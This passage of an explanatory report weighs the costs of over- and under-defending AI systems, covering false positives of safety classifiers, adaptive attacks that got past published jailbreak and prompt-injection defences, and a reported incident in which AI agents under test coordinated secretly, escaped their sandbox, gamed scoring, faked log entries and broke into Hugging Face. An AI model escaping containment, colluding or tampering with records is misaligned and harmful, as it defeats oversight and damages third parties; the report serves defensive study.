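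When the game changed to 24 targets and nine guards, the model beat MATCH eight times and lost three times using its old weights. After the researchers re-estimated the weights with new data, it won 11 times and lost once. The need for new data favours modelling attackers who strike often. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) makes a similar point about poachers, who attack repeatedly, plan each attack less carefully and leave more data to learn from. A developer can learn a lot from thousands of people trying to misuse a chatbot, but it may never see enough thefts by states to build such a model.

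The experts also played for small stakes in a game that showed them all the rewards and probabilities. An intelligence service planning a real theft would have to find these out itself, but could take months and have colleagues check the plan. The experiments show that trained people make mistakes in a short game, which is weak evidence about how a state would choose.

### Decoys in a simulated network

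*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, August 2026) simulates a game in which a defender places decoys in a computer network of 8 or 16 machines with real, publicly known software flaws. It compares the standard method, which assumes a perfectly rational attacker, with one that assumes quantal response, in which the attacker makes mistakes but chooses better options more often than worse ones. Across 25 settings of the game, the second method improved the defender's average score by 46% to 175%.

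Those percentages overstate the difference in the main experiment, where the defender scored about −77 on the 16-machine network with either method and the second method gained between 0.03 and 0.49 points. The 25 settings also used different scales, so a gain of 175% doesn't mean damage fell by that much. Rahman and colleagues call the absolute margins modest and put more weight on their consistency, since the second method scored higher in every comparison across a range of $\lambda$ values, even when the assumed value was wrong.

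The gain came mainly from how the two methods treat ties. The standard method tends to make several machines equally attractive to the attacker, then assumes the attacker will pick the one best for the defender. On the 16-machine network, five machines were tied. A quantal-response attacker spreads its attacks evenly among them, so the defender does worse than the standard method predicts. The gap was about half a point in the main experiment, but about 17 points when the researchers used an older system for scoring the flaws. Any company with several identical servers could have the same problem.

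On the eight-machine network, a fairly erratic attacker, with a $\lambda$ of 0.5, did more harm than a perfectly rational one. The defender's best score was −51.2 against the erratic attacker and −48.9 against the rational one. This can happen because the attacker's gains don't equal the defender's losses, so a choice that is bad for the attacker can also be worse for the defender. In a game where they are equal, as De Nittis and Trovò explain, planning for a perfectly rational attacker is the same as minimax. In other games, it doesn't necessarily prepare the defender for the worst case.

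No people took part in the simulation. Each attacker struck only once and couldn't learn. The typical values of $\lambda$ came from experiments on physical security, and both networks had the same eight flaws. The quantal-response method also did slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against attackers who usually or always chose the single best target.

### Bad choices are different from weak attacks

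In the gate game, anyone who picked an unguarded gate won, whether they were an intelligence officer or an online worker. The experiments therefore measured how well people choose a target, not whether they could break into it. A low $\lambda$ is not evidence that an attacker lacks money, tools or skill, so the developer has to measure those separately.

Suppose a gang uses a previously unknown software flaw to break into a company's server, but finds only an obsolete model because it guessed wrong about where the new one was. The gang could probably have broken into the right server too, whereas an amateur might identify that server at once and have no way in. If the company concludes from the gang's mistake that its attackers are incompetent, it will leave the new model exposed to the gang's next attempt.

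The remedies also differ. Attackers who choose badly may hit targets that a perfect planner would ignore, so the defender should keep some protection on those. When attackers have limited means, the defender should make the targets that matter harder to reach. In the ten-unit example, the 39% and 5% measure how much each unit of defence achieves against each attacker, and researchers can't get either number from a study of how people choose gates.

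A capable AI system may combine strengths and limits in a way that human attackers rarely do. It might compare thousands of targets without getting tired or careless, so a $\lambda$ estimated from people could be far too low for it, but it might also have no network access and no money. A developer worried about such a system can assume that it will choose its target almost perfectly and still rely on the limits to its access, provided the developer has tested those limits.

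## Count the costs of defending against unlikely attacks

In the ten-unit example, the developer knew how much harm each unit of effort would prevent, but real defenders rarely know this. They can see what a safeguard costs, but after a year without a successful attack, they can't tell whether the safeguard stopped attackers or nobody tried. This is especially a problem for defenders who assume a very strong adversary, because that assumption seems to justify almost any safeguard.

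### Why defences accumulate

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley compares two claims about a defence. The first is that it is sufficient, so anyone who uses it is safe. A single successful attack refutes this. The second is that it is necessary, so anyone without it is insecure. Refuting this would require finding a secure system that lacks the defence, but nobody can observe whether a system will stay secure in future. Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but someone who thinks longer passwords are necessary can always reply that the attack hasn't happened yet.

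When attackers find a way in, the defender adds a measure against it, but no number of years without an attack can show that an older measure was useless. New evidence can therefore only lengthen the list of defences, which can become impossible to follow. For example, experts tell people to use a different strong password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts would have to memorise about 4,525 random bits, as much information as the first 1,362 decimal places of pi.

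Without data on outcomes, defenders can't rank the measures either. If one measure protects against attackers who guess passwords and another against attackers who look over people's shoulders, the choice depends on which attacker sounds more plausible. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts disagreed widely about which advice to ordinary users was important.

Mathematicians can prove that a measure is necessary, but only for a goal they have defined. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages, but someone who uses a shorter key may still keep their messages from an enemy.

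Herley's argument also applies to assumptions about the adversary. A successful attack can show that a defender was wrong to assume attackers can't do something, such as factor a 2,048-bit number, but no observation will show that a defender was wrong to assume they can. An unbounded assumption can therefore waste money for years without anyone noticing. This isn't enough reason to prefer a bounded one, because a developer may not discover its mistake until its weights have been stolen, when it is too late.

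Herley's partial remedy is to state in advance when a measure should make a visible difference. For example, no evidence could refute the claim that short passwords are insecure, but a year of records could refute the prediction that attackers will break into at least 50 of a company's 1,000 accounts if their owners keep short passwords.

### Advice that costs more than the attack

Mickens recommended good passwords, but five years earlier Herley's *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) had questioned much of the advice about them. Herley argues that people who ignore security advice act rationally, because following it would usually burden them more than the attacks do.

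Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year, and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than this to follow wastes more time than it saves, even if it stops every attack.

Herley made a similar calculation for phishing, in which criminals use fake emails and websites to steal passwords. He assumed 180 million American adults were online and that their time was worth $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. If each of them spent a minute a day checking web addresses, the checking would cost $15.9 billion a year. Direct losses from phishing were about $60 million a year, so the checking would cost about 265 times as much as the thefts.

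Herley thinks security experts misjudge users because the experts describe the worst case, while users care about what usually happens. If a fraction $p$ of users fall victim each year, a victim loses $1/p$ times the average loss per user. He put $p$ at 0.37% for phishing, so a victim loses about 270 times the average.

The $60 million leaves out victims' time and the damage to banks' reputations, though these would have to be enormous to close the gap. More seriously, it includes only the losses that remained despite people's existing precautions. A new precaution can't prevent more than those losses, but dropping an old one could cause more, since an attack may be rare because the old precaution works.

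### What if the attack has never happened?

Someone who defends against rare catastrophes can reply that they would expect to go a long time without seeing one. As Herley acknowledges, passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks.

Rare attacks are also hard to study statistically. Suppose an attack hits one user in a million each year and a safeguard halves that rate. With ten million users in each group, a company would expect ten victims a year without the safeguard and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After four years it would expect 40 and 20, which would be fairly convincing. A company can't make this comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no victims to count.

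The reply is right that a clean record doesn't make a safeguard useless, but it doesn't show how much the safeguard is worth. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, and a safeguard halves the chance of it. If the chance would otherwise be 1 in 10,000 a year, the safeguard prevents $50 million of expected damage a year. If it would be 1 in 1,000, the safeguard prevents $500 million. If the safeguard also takes one second a day from each of 100 million users, their lost time is worth about $147 million a year at Herley's $14.50 an hour. The safeguard is then worth having in the second case but not in the first, and it breaks even when the chance is about 1 in 3,400 a year.

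Nobody can determine the chance of an attack from a record of zero attacks. But a team can at least work out how likely an attack would have to be to justify the defense, then ask whether anyone believes the actual chance is higher. Without that break-even figure, the reply would justify defending against every conceivable attack.

Parts of the defence can also be tested without a catastrophe. A crew can lower the lifeboats in harbour and time how long it takes to board them. A developer can pay a red team to attack its safeguards, and can look for real attempts that failed. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports on one such case. But evidence from real attempts is ambiguous. As Tom's Guide points out, a legitimate scientist and someone building a weapon could ask many of the same questions, and an attacker can split a project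 into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. Developers therefore can't treat the number of blocked users as the number of attacks prevented. It is hardest to learn what attackers would have done without the safeguard.

### Refusals and computing time

Some costs of AI safeguards are easier to measure. Constitutional classifiers are programs that monitor a model's conversations and block harmful ones. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed. The rules might permit help with college chemistry homework but not with making a chemical weapon.

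Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype refused many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. An updated version was less strict and cheaper to run, but it still raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The refusal figure is rough because it amounts to only about 19 extra refusals.

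Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a design that needs less computation. A simple probe checks every conversation using the numbers the model computes while writing its answer, and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. They tested the design for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything, and compared it with three earlier versions.

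| Version | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of traffic it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers, the cheaper one first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final design adds about 1% to compute use and cut refusals of harmless queries by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The paper's table suggests a smaller reduction of about a third, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073%. The final design also refused slightly more than the two intermediate versions. Its clearest advantage is that it uses much less compute.

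A refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, can still affect some users heavily because it is an average over everyone who uses the model, including people who only want help with an email. If biologists sent one request in 1,000 and received all the refusals, they would lose half of their requests.

Safeguards have become broader as models have become more capable. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of requests, because a session can contain many requests. Triggering a safeguard is also less disruptive to the user than a refusal, because a less capable model answers instead.

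A measured false-positive rate can soon be out of date. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test that uses harmless exam questions, presents its rates as a snapshot because the classifier can change while the model stays the same.

### What legitimate researchers lose

Biologists have borne much of the burden of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many false alarms, but thought misuse could be catastrophic and didn't want to hold the model back from everyone else for weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology queries sent to a weaker model by about 85%.

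That mainly helped people who wanted to understand a lab result or study biology, and healthcare professionals with clinical questions. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Harmless and harmful work are hard to tell apart because they often involve the same steps. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

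Some of the work that safeguards block is itself defensive. If a safeguard against biological weapons slows down vaccine research, any resulting delay in protection should count against it. Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, so the safeguard may still be worthwhile. But the published figures show how often the safeguard triggers, which is a poor measure of how much research it delays.

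Security researchers have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, but part of that drop comes from a rule change that lets users search for software vulnerabilities, rather than from a more accurate classifier. The model still won't develop exploits, the working attacks that defenders often need to prove that a flaw is serious. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at hacking, and expected to keep blocking some harmless uses.

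Vetting can reduce these losses. Anthropic initially limited biologists and chemists to its less capable Opus models while it worked with the US government on an access programme for life scientists. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists and security teams can now apply for advanced capabilities through separate verification programmes. Vetted researchers can do work that remains blocked for everyone else. But someone has to check each applicant, and legitimate researchers who don't qualify still lose access.

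AI researchers objected to another set of limits, which restricted the use of Fable 5 to develop frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and decided to make these safeguards visible, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff". If researchers can't see when a safeguard has triggered, they can't report its mistakes, so the developer may underestimate how much it hinders their work.

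### Research on attackers who may not exist

Assuming an unrealistic adversary can also waste researchers' time. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argued that most papers on defending image classifiers studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security problem. Many assumed an attacker who could change each pixel only slightly. But someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign has no reason to make the change hard to see, and could knock the sign over instead.

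*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the six attacks that researchers study most with industry practice. It surveyed 271 people who worked with AI about outsiders' access to their systems. All six attacks were possible against some of the systems, but research papers often assumed that attackers had more access than outsiders really had.

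For example, most papers on poisoning a model's training data assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of it. Only 6.6% of respondents said outsiders could access their training data directly. Attackers might also plant material in public sources, but few respondents took between 10% and 30% of their data from such sources. Attacks that fool a model by using its internal parameters were possible against only 4.1% of the systems, compared with 34.6% for attacks that don't need them.

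Researchers also tended to study attackers who make a moderate number of queries. Of 40 papers on copying a model by querying it, 25 studied attacks that needed between 100 and 100,000 queries. Only about 12% of respondents set a query limit in that range. More than a third allowed no queries, and about 16% set no limit. Systems with no limit are also open to these attacks, so the mismatch between the papers and respondents' systems is smaller than the 12% suggests.

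The survey covered the access that companies allow, which is a poor guide to what a thief or a dishonest employee could get. It is also from 2023, and the researchers didn't recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Anyone can now send large numbers of queries to a public chatbot, so the finding that outsiders often have little or no access doesn't apply to public chatbots.

### Does preparing for unrealistic attacks help?

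In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested on three tasks whether training against unrealistic attacks also protects against realistic ones. They trained classifiers on examples from fast, unrealistic attacks, then attacked them with methods that could work in practice. Defenders could save a lot of computing time if the protection carries over, because the realistic attack on a malware detector took about 45 seconds per example and the fastest unrealistic one took 0.002 seconds.

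The first task was to detect traffic from botnets, networks of hijacked computers. On one dataset, a realistic attack evaded the ordinary classifier every time. Training the classifier on unrealistic examples stopped every attack, as did training it on realistic ones.

With text, training on unrealistic examples only partly protected against realistic attacks. The unrealistic attack misspelled words, changing "poorly executed comedy" to "pKorly executed comedy", while the realistic one replaced words with near-synonyms, as in "faintly executed comedy". On a set of offensive tweets, accuracy against the realistic attack was 12% without hardening, 19% after training on misspellings and 43% after training on synonyms.

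The ordinary malware detector caught 76% of the realistically altered files. Training on unrealistic examples left this rate almost unchanged, and using four times as many made no difference. Training on realistic examples raised the rate to 95%.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that unrealistic examples helped when they changed the input in much the same direction as the real attack. For malware, the unrealistic examples changed the input in a different direction and by far too little. The unrealistic attackers could ignore some or all of the rules that keep a program working but made tiny changes, whereas the realistic attacker followed the rules and made large ones. A defender who removes one limit on the adversary may still prepare for the wrong attack because another limit is too tight.

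These were small classifiers, and the exact results may not carry over to language models. Some recent work on misuse describes its attackers more concretely. In 2025, both Clymer and colleagues and the Princeton researchers gave their attackers a stated budget, and the laboratory trial published in 2026 recruited real novices. But the problem hasn't disappeared. In August 2026, Rahman and colleagues tested their network decoys against simulated attackers only.

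### Signs of over-defending

A team over-defends when it spends more on stopping a threat than preventing the harm is worth. Each of the following signs is a reason to review a safeguard, though none proves that the team is over-defending.

1. Nobody can name a result that would lead the team to drop the safeguard. Herley's argument suggests that such a safeguard will stay forever, whether or not it works. For a misuse classifier, the result might be that red-teamers do just as well without it.
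2. The list of safeguards only grows. If the team has added ten in two years and removed none, either every one was a good choice or nobody is checking.
3. The safeguard would cost too much even if it worked perfectly. For common attacks, the team can compare its cost with the total losses, as Herley did. For rare ones, it can calculate the break-even probability. If a safeguard costs $50 million a year and would completely prevent a $10 billion catastrophe, it is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of that catastrophe is at least 0.5%.
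4. The team knows the average cost but not who pays it. It should measure the refusal rate separately for groups such as virologists and security testers, and ask what they did after a refusal.
5. Attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If the weaker model that takes over a blocked request gives an equally useful answer, the block delays legitimate users and protects nobody.
6. The team narrows the safeguard and the tests come out the same. Anthropic's August update removed most of the biology blocks, and the company verified that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. Much of the original blocking was therefore a safety margin. A margin can be sensible at launch, when nobody knows how well the classifier works, but the team should set a date for testing a smaller one.

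## Recognise a defence built for too weak an adversary

A team can also make the opposite mistake and rely on a defence that its actual adversary can beat. This often happens because the team tests the defence only against published attacks. The defence passes, and later someone who has studied it designs a new attack that works.

Researchers who defend image classifiers have made this mistake for years. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, and got past seven. Some defences only stopped the standard search methods from finding images the classifier would get wrong. They looked secure in tests, but those images still existed.

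In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes a later defence from a top security conference. The classifier was right on 92% of ordinary images, and on 100% of a sample that its designers had attacked. An attack should lower accuracy, so something was wrong with the test. Carlini changed one character of the code, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%. He estimates that researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers on this problem in ten years, yet the best results levelled off in the four years after 2020.

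### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same habit among people who defend language models. They re-tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden help, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never worked.

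Nasr and colleagues picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defence. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much computing power it took to break. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, since automatic graders can be fooled.

| How the defence works | How often adaptive attacks succeeded |
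|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, over 95% each; RPO, 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, every case tested; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, over 90% each; PIGuard, 71% |
| Relies on a check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, every case tested; MELON, 95% |

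Standard fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one as its original paper did.

Hiding MELON's design would have prevented only about a fifth of the successful attacks. Attacks designed without any knowledge of it still succeeded 76% of the time.

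Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. A company that used only the automated attack would have missed almost a third of the weaknesses.

According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues had already tested eight defences against prompt injection in this way and got past all of them, with attack success rates above 50%.

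### Results from 2026

Later tests mostly agree, but the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks varies in size. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the defences with the best scores on fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) found a much smaller gap for the DRIFT defence. On one model, the attack success rate rose from 3.9% with fixed attacks to 9.0% with adaptive ones, and on another from 0.3% to 1.5%. The rate more than doubled on every model, but DRIFT still stopped most attacks.

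*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine defences meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that succeeded used ordinary software to check each answer before the user saw it, and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That software had a narrower job than the model, because a developer who knows the secrets can tell a program what to look for, but nobody can list every harmful answer.

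The newest test measures how much the result depends on the attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of AI agents at Google DeepMind look for prompt injections in 100 scenarios. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the defending model resisted 150 attempts.

| Defending model | Attacked by Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacked by Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacked by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacked by Gemini 4 Argon |
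|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

If Google had tested Gemini 4 Argon only against its older models, Argon would have had a perfect score. Argon resisted an attacker as capable as itself in 87 scenarios, but that fell to 66 when the attacker could make 320 attempts. Attacks people devised in a public competition worked less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, so by late 2026 human testers could miss weaknesses that AI agents found.

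These figures overstate the danger to users in some ways. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google puts around the model. The attackers also only had to make the model take an action unrelated to the user's request, and the action was often harmless. A model might follow a harmless unrelated instruction but refuse one to steal a password.

AI agents can also improve the attack methods themselves. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help devised attack methods that beat more than 30 existing methods when the attacker has a copy of the model's weights. It proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence.

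### Why language models are hard to test

Each picture shown to an image classifier has a right answer, and researchers can limit how much an attacker may change the picture. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have neither advantage with language models, because nobody has a formula for "harmful" and an attacker can type anything. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model. An adversary who can write anything is realistic, but makes two defences hard to compare, because each team of testers explores a different small part of the possible attacks.

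Measuring success is also difficult. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even a useless one. Missing harmful answers is a worse error for a defender, because if a developer builds a filter that works much like the judge, both will miss the same ones and the filter will get a nearly perfect score. A model can also score perfectly by refusing everything. And because companies change their models without announcing it, a researcher who repeats a test may be testing a different model.

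In his talk, Carlini says he could find out within two days whether a defence for image classifiers works, but he doesn't think anyone can do this for a language model. He accepts that text may be easier to defend, because it has far fewer possible inputs than images do. He worries that someone could solve the problem and nobody would be able to tell.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are harder to attack in the average case, but argue that the worst case has barely improved. The Google DeepMind results suggest that this is too pessimistic for prompt injection. With the same attacker and the same 150 attempts, resistance rose from 3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 87% for Gemini 4 Argon. But attackers improve too. When each of the four models attacked itself, resistance rose much less steadily, at 17%, 82%, 73% and 87%. A developer should therefore judge a new model against the attackers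 it will face rather than those its predecessor faced.

Rando and colleagues recommend that scientists also study smaller problems with exact rules, such as attacks limited to a fixed number of words. Good results on these problems would be easier to trust, but would cover only attackers who obey the rules.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to find out the most its models could do. That was reasonable for this purpose, but it meant that the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agents ran, had to contain them without those safeguards.

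Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI says it based its controls on its "understanding of the threat at the time". It doesn't list its assumptions, so the left column below is partly inferred from how it set up and restarted the tests.

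| What the test relied on | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents would work in isolation from one another | About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack |
| The sandbox would control access to the internet | Agents got out through unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied their software |
| Agents could solve the tasks as intended | No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed |
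| Repairs on 5 and 6 July made it safe to resume testing on 7 July | Agents reached the public internet again on 8 July |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports a total of about 17,600 actions.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the tasks' solutions, but METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but expected an automated scorer to read their records and disqualify them. The scorer didn't check the records, so the agents had overestimated their own adversary. Some even risked failing their own task to gather information for the group, which a developer would not expect from agents that each pursue only their own score.

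An example shows why isolation mattered. Suppose a break-in takes three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. An isolated agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. With 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 0.12%. If they share what they find, the group needs only one agent to make each discovery. The chance that all 1,200 miss a given discovery is $0.99^{1200}$, about 6 in a million, so the group is almost certain to succeed. The numbers are invented, and real discoveries aren't independent, but a developer who had tested one agent at a time would have learned little about the group.

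OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that the attention and coordination of human attackers limit a sophisticated attack.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had evidence against its assumptions weeks earlier. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and recognised the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing two days later, although the people in charge of incident response still didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

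The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm, about activity on its own systems that was not part of the attack. Staff did not find the link to Hugging Face until 20 July, while investigating that alarm. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes OpenAI's monitoring as inadequate, and OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

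OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had used similar monitoring before the attack, but mostly on models that helped its staff write code, and not on the models it was testing for hacking ability.

### Why a quiet record proves little

OpenAI learned of its mistake partly because the victim noticed and spoke up. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) warns that published cases may also be a biased sample, because successful attacks by sophisticated groups may never become public. RAND's national security experts believed the same about attacks by states.

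How reassuring a quiet year is depends on how many attacks the developer would have noticed. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will steal its weights this year, and its monitoring would catch 30% of thefts. If the year passes without an alarm, the chance that a theft has happened anyway is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.7}{0.2\times0.7+0.8}\approx 15\%.$$

The quiet year lowered the estimate only from 20% to 15%. If the monitoring caught 90% of thefts, the same quiet year would have lowered it to about 2%.

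A developer can estimate this detection rate by having a red team stage thefts without warning the people who watch for alarms. The estimate will be too high for attackers who hide better than the red team. An attacker may also alter the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the agents' records it examined contained faked entries. The ones it saw were all small tests, but it couldn't rule out others. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors rely on, so the two accounts don't fully agree on how far investigators can trust the records.

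Delay matters most when the developer can't undo the harm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the stolen passwords and keys, and improved its alarms so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. New keys stop further access but don't retrieve files already copied.

### What a beaten defence is still worth

Most attackers are not experts with unlimited time. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to install and can block unsophisticated attacks, even though every detector they tested failed against determined attackers. A safeguard that only slows attackers still lowers the yearly risk in Clymer and colleagues' model.

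Suppose 1,000 people attack a system, 950 using copies of published attacks and 50 using new attacks they designed themselves. A defence stops 99% of the copied attacks and 5% of the new ones. All 1,000 attacks would succeed without the defence, but only about 57 succeed with it, a fall of 94%. The defence is clearly worth having if every successful attack does the same damage. But if a successful new attack does 100 times as much damage as a successful copied one, the defence reduces total damage by only 20%. A developer therefore needs to know which attackers do most of the harm before judging the defence by the number of attacks it blocks.

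Once an expert publishes a new attack, the defence also fails against copiers until the developer repairs it. AI agents that design attacks make this worse, because they let a person with money but no expertise mount attacks like one of the 50.

Several imperfect defences together may work better than the results for a single defence suggest. Kurakin and colleagues also attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's surrounding protections switched on. Their method succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, and an older published attack succeeded in 2. The scenarios, the attacking model and the number of attempts all differed from the main experiment, so the low success rate can't be attributed entirely to the extra protections. Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of detectors, which suggests that adding more of the same kind of defence helps less than adding a different kind.

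A weak defence does the most damage when a developer trusts it enough to take risks they would otherwise avoid. A detector that stops 90% of careless attacks is useful on an assistant that can only read a calendar. But if the developer lets the assistant send payments because the detector scored well in testing, users may be worse off than if they had never had the detector.

### Signs of under-defending

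Any of these should lead a team to test its defence again, against a stronger adversary.

- Every attack in the tests is older than the defence. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they often know best where it is weak.
- The test attacks fail against an undefended system too, or make it perform better. In both cases the fault may lie in the attack, as it did with the classifier that scored 100%.
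- Results keep getting worse as the attacker makes more attempts. Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell from 87% to 66% between 150 and 320 attempts, and nobody knows where it would level off.
- The team has never used its own best model as the attacker. Outsiders may soon have one as good.
- The plan treats several attackers, or several safeguards, as independent, and nobody has checked. For AI agents, this means looking for ways they could leave each other messages. For safeguards, it means looking for one trick that defeats them all.
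- Staff find a harmless explanation for an alarm and let the activity continue. They should at least write down what they would expect to see next if the explanation were wrong.
- A repair closes one route while the attacker still has the same reason to get in. OpenAI's agents still had impossible tasks after the July repairs, and they found another way out within about a day.
- The team hears about a break-in from the victim, a customer or a journalist before its own monitoring reports it. Fixing the flaw is then only half the work, because the same monitoring may have missed earlier attacks, and someone has to go back through the old records to look for them.

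## How AI developers have set the limit

Outsiders had to infer much of what OpenAI assumed about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. For some other dangers, AI developers publish their assumptions in advance, in voluntary safety policies that base a model's protections on its abilities. A useful policy specifies the attacker, gives evidence for the attacker's limits and explains what the company will do about anyone stronger.

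### Four adversaries in one policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets four thresholds and gives two lists of protections for each. The first list contains the protections Anthropic plans to implement whatever its competitors do. The second contains those it thinks every leading developer should implement, which Anthropic does not commit to following on its own.

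| What the AI can do | Main adversary | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help make known chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Keep or improve its current protections, called ASL-3 | Safeguards that individuals and small teams can't reliably get past; precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed for new weapons of this kind | A team with millions of dollars | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise governments on early detection | Safeguards that hold against well-funded teams; security at roughly SL4 |
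| Carry out sabotage from a trusted position | The AI itself | Publish its assessment of the risk | A strong argument that the AI won't make a later catastrophe much likelier |
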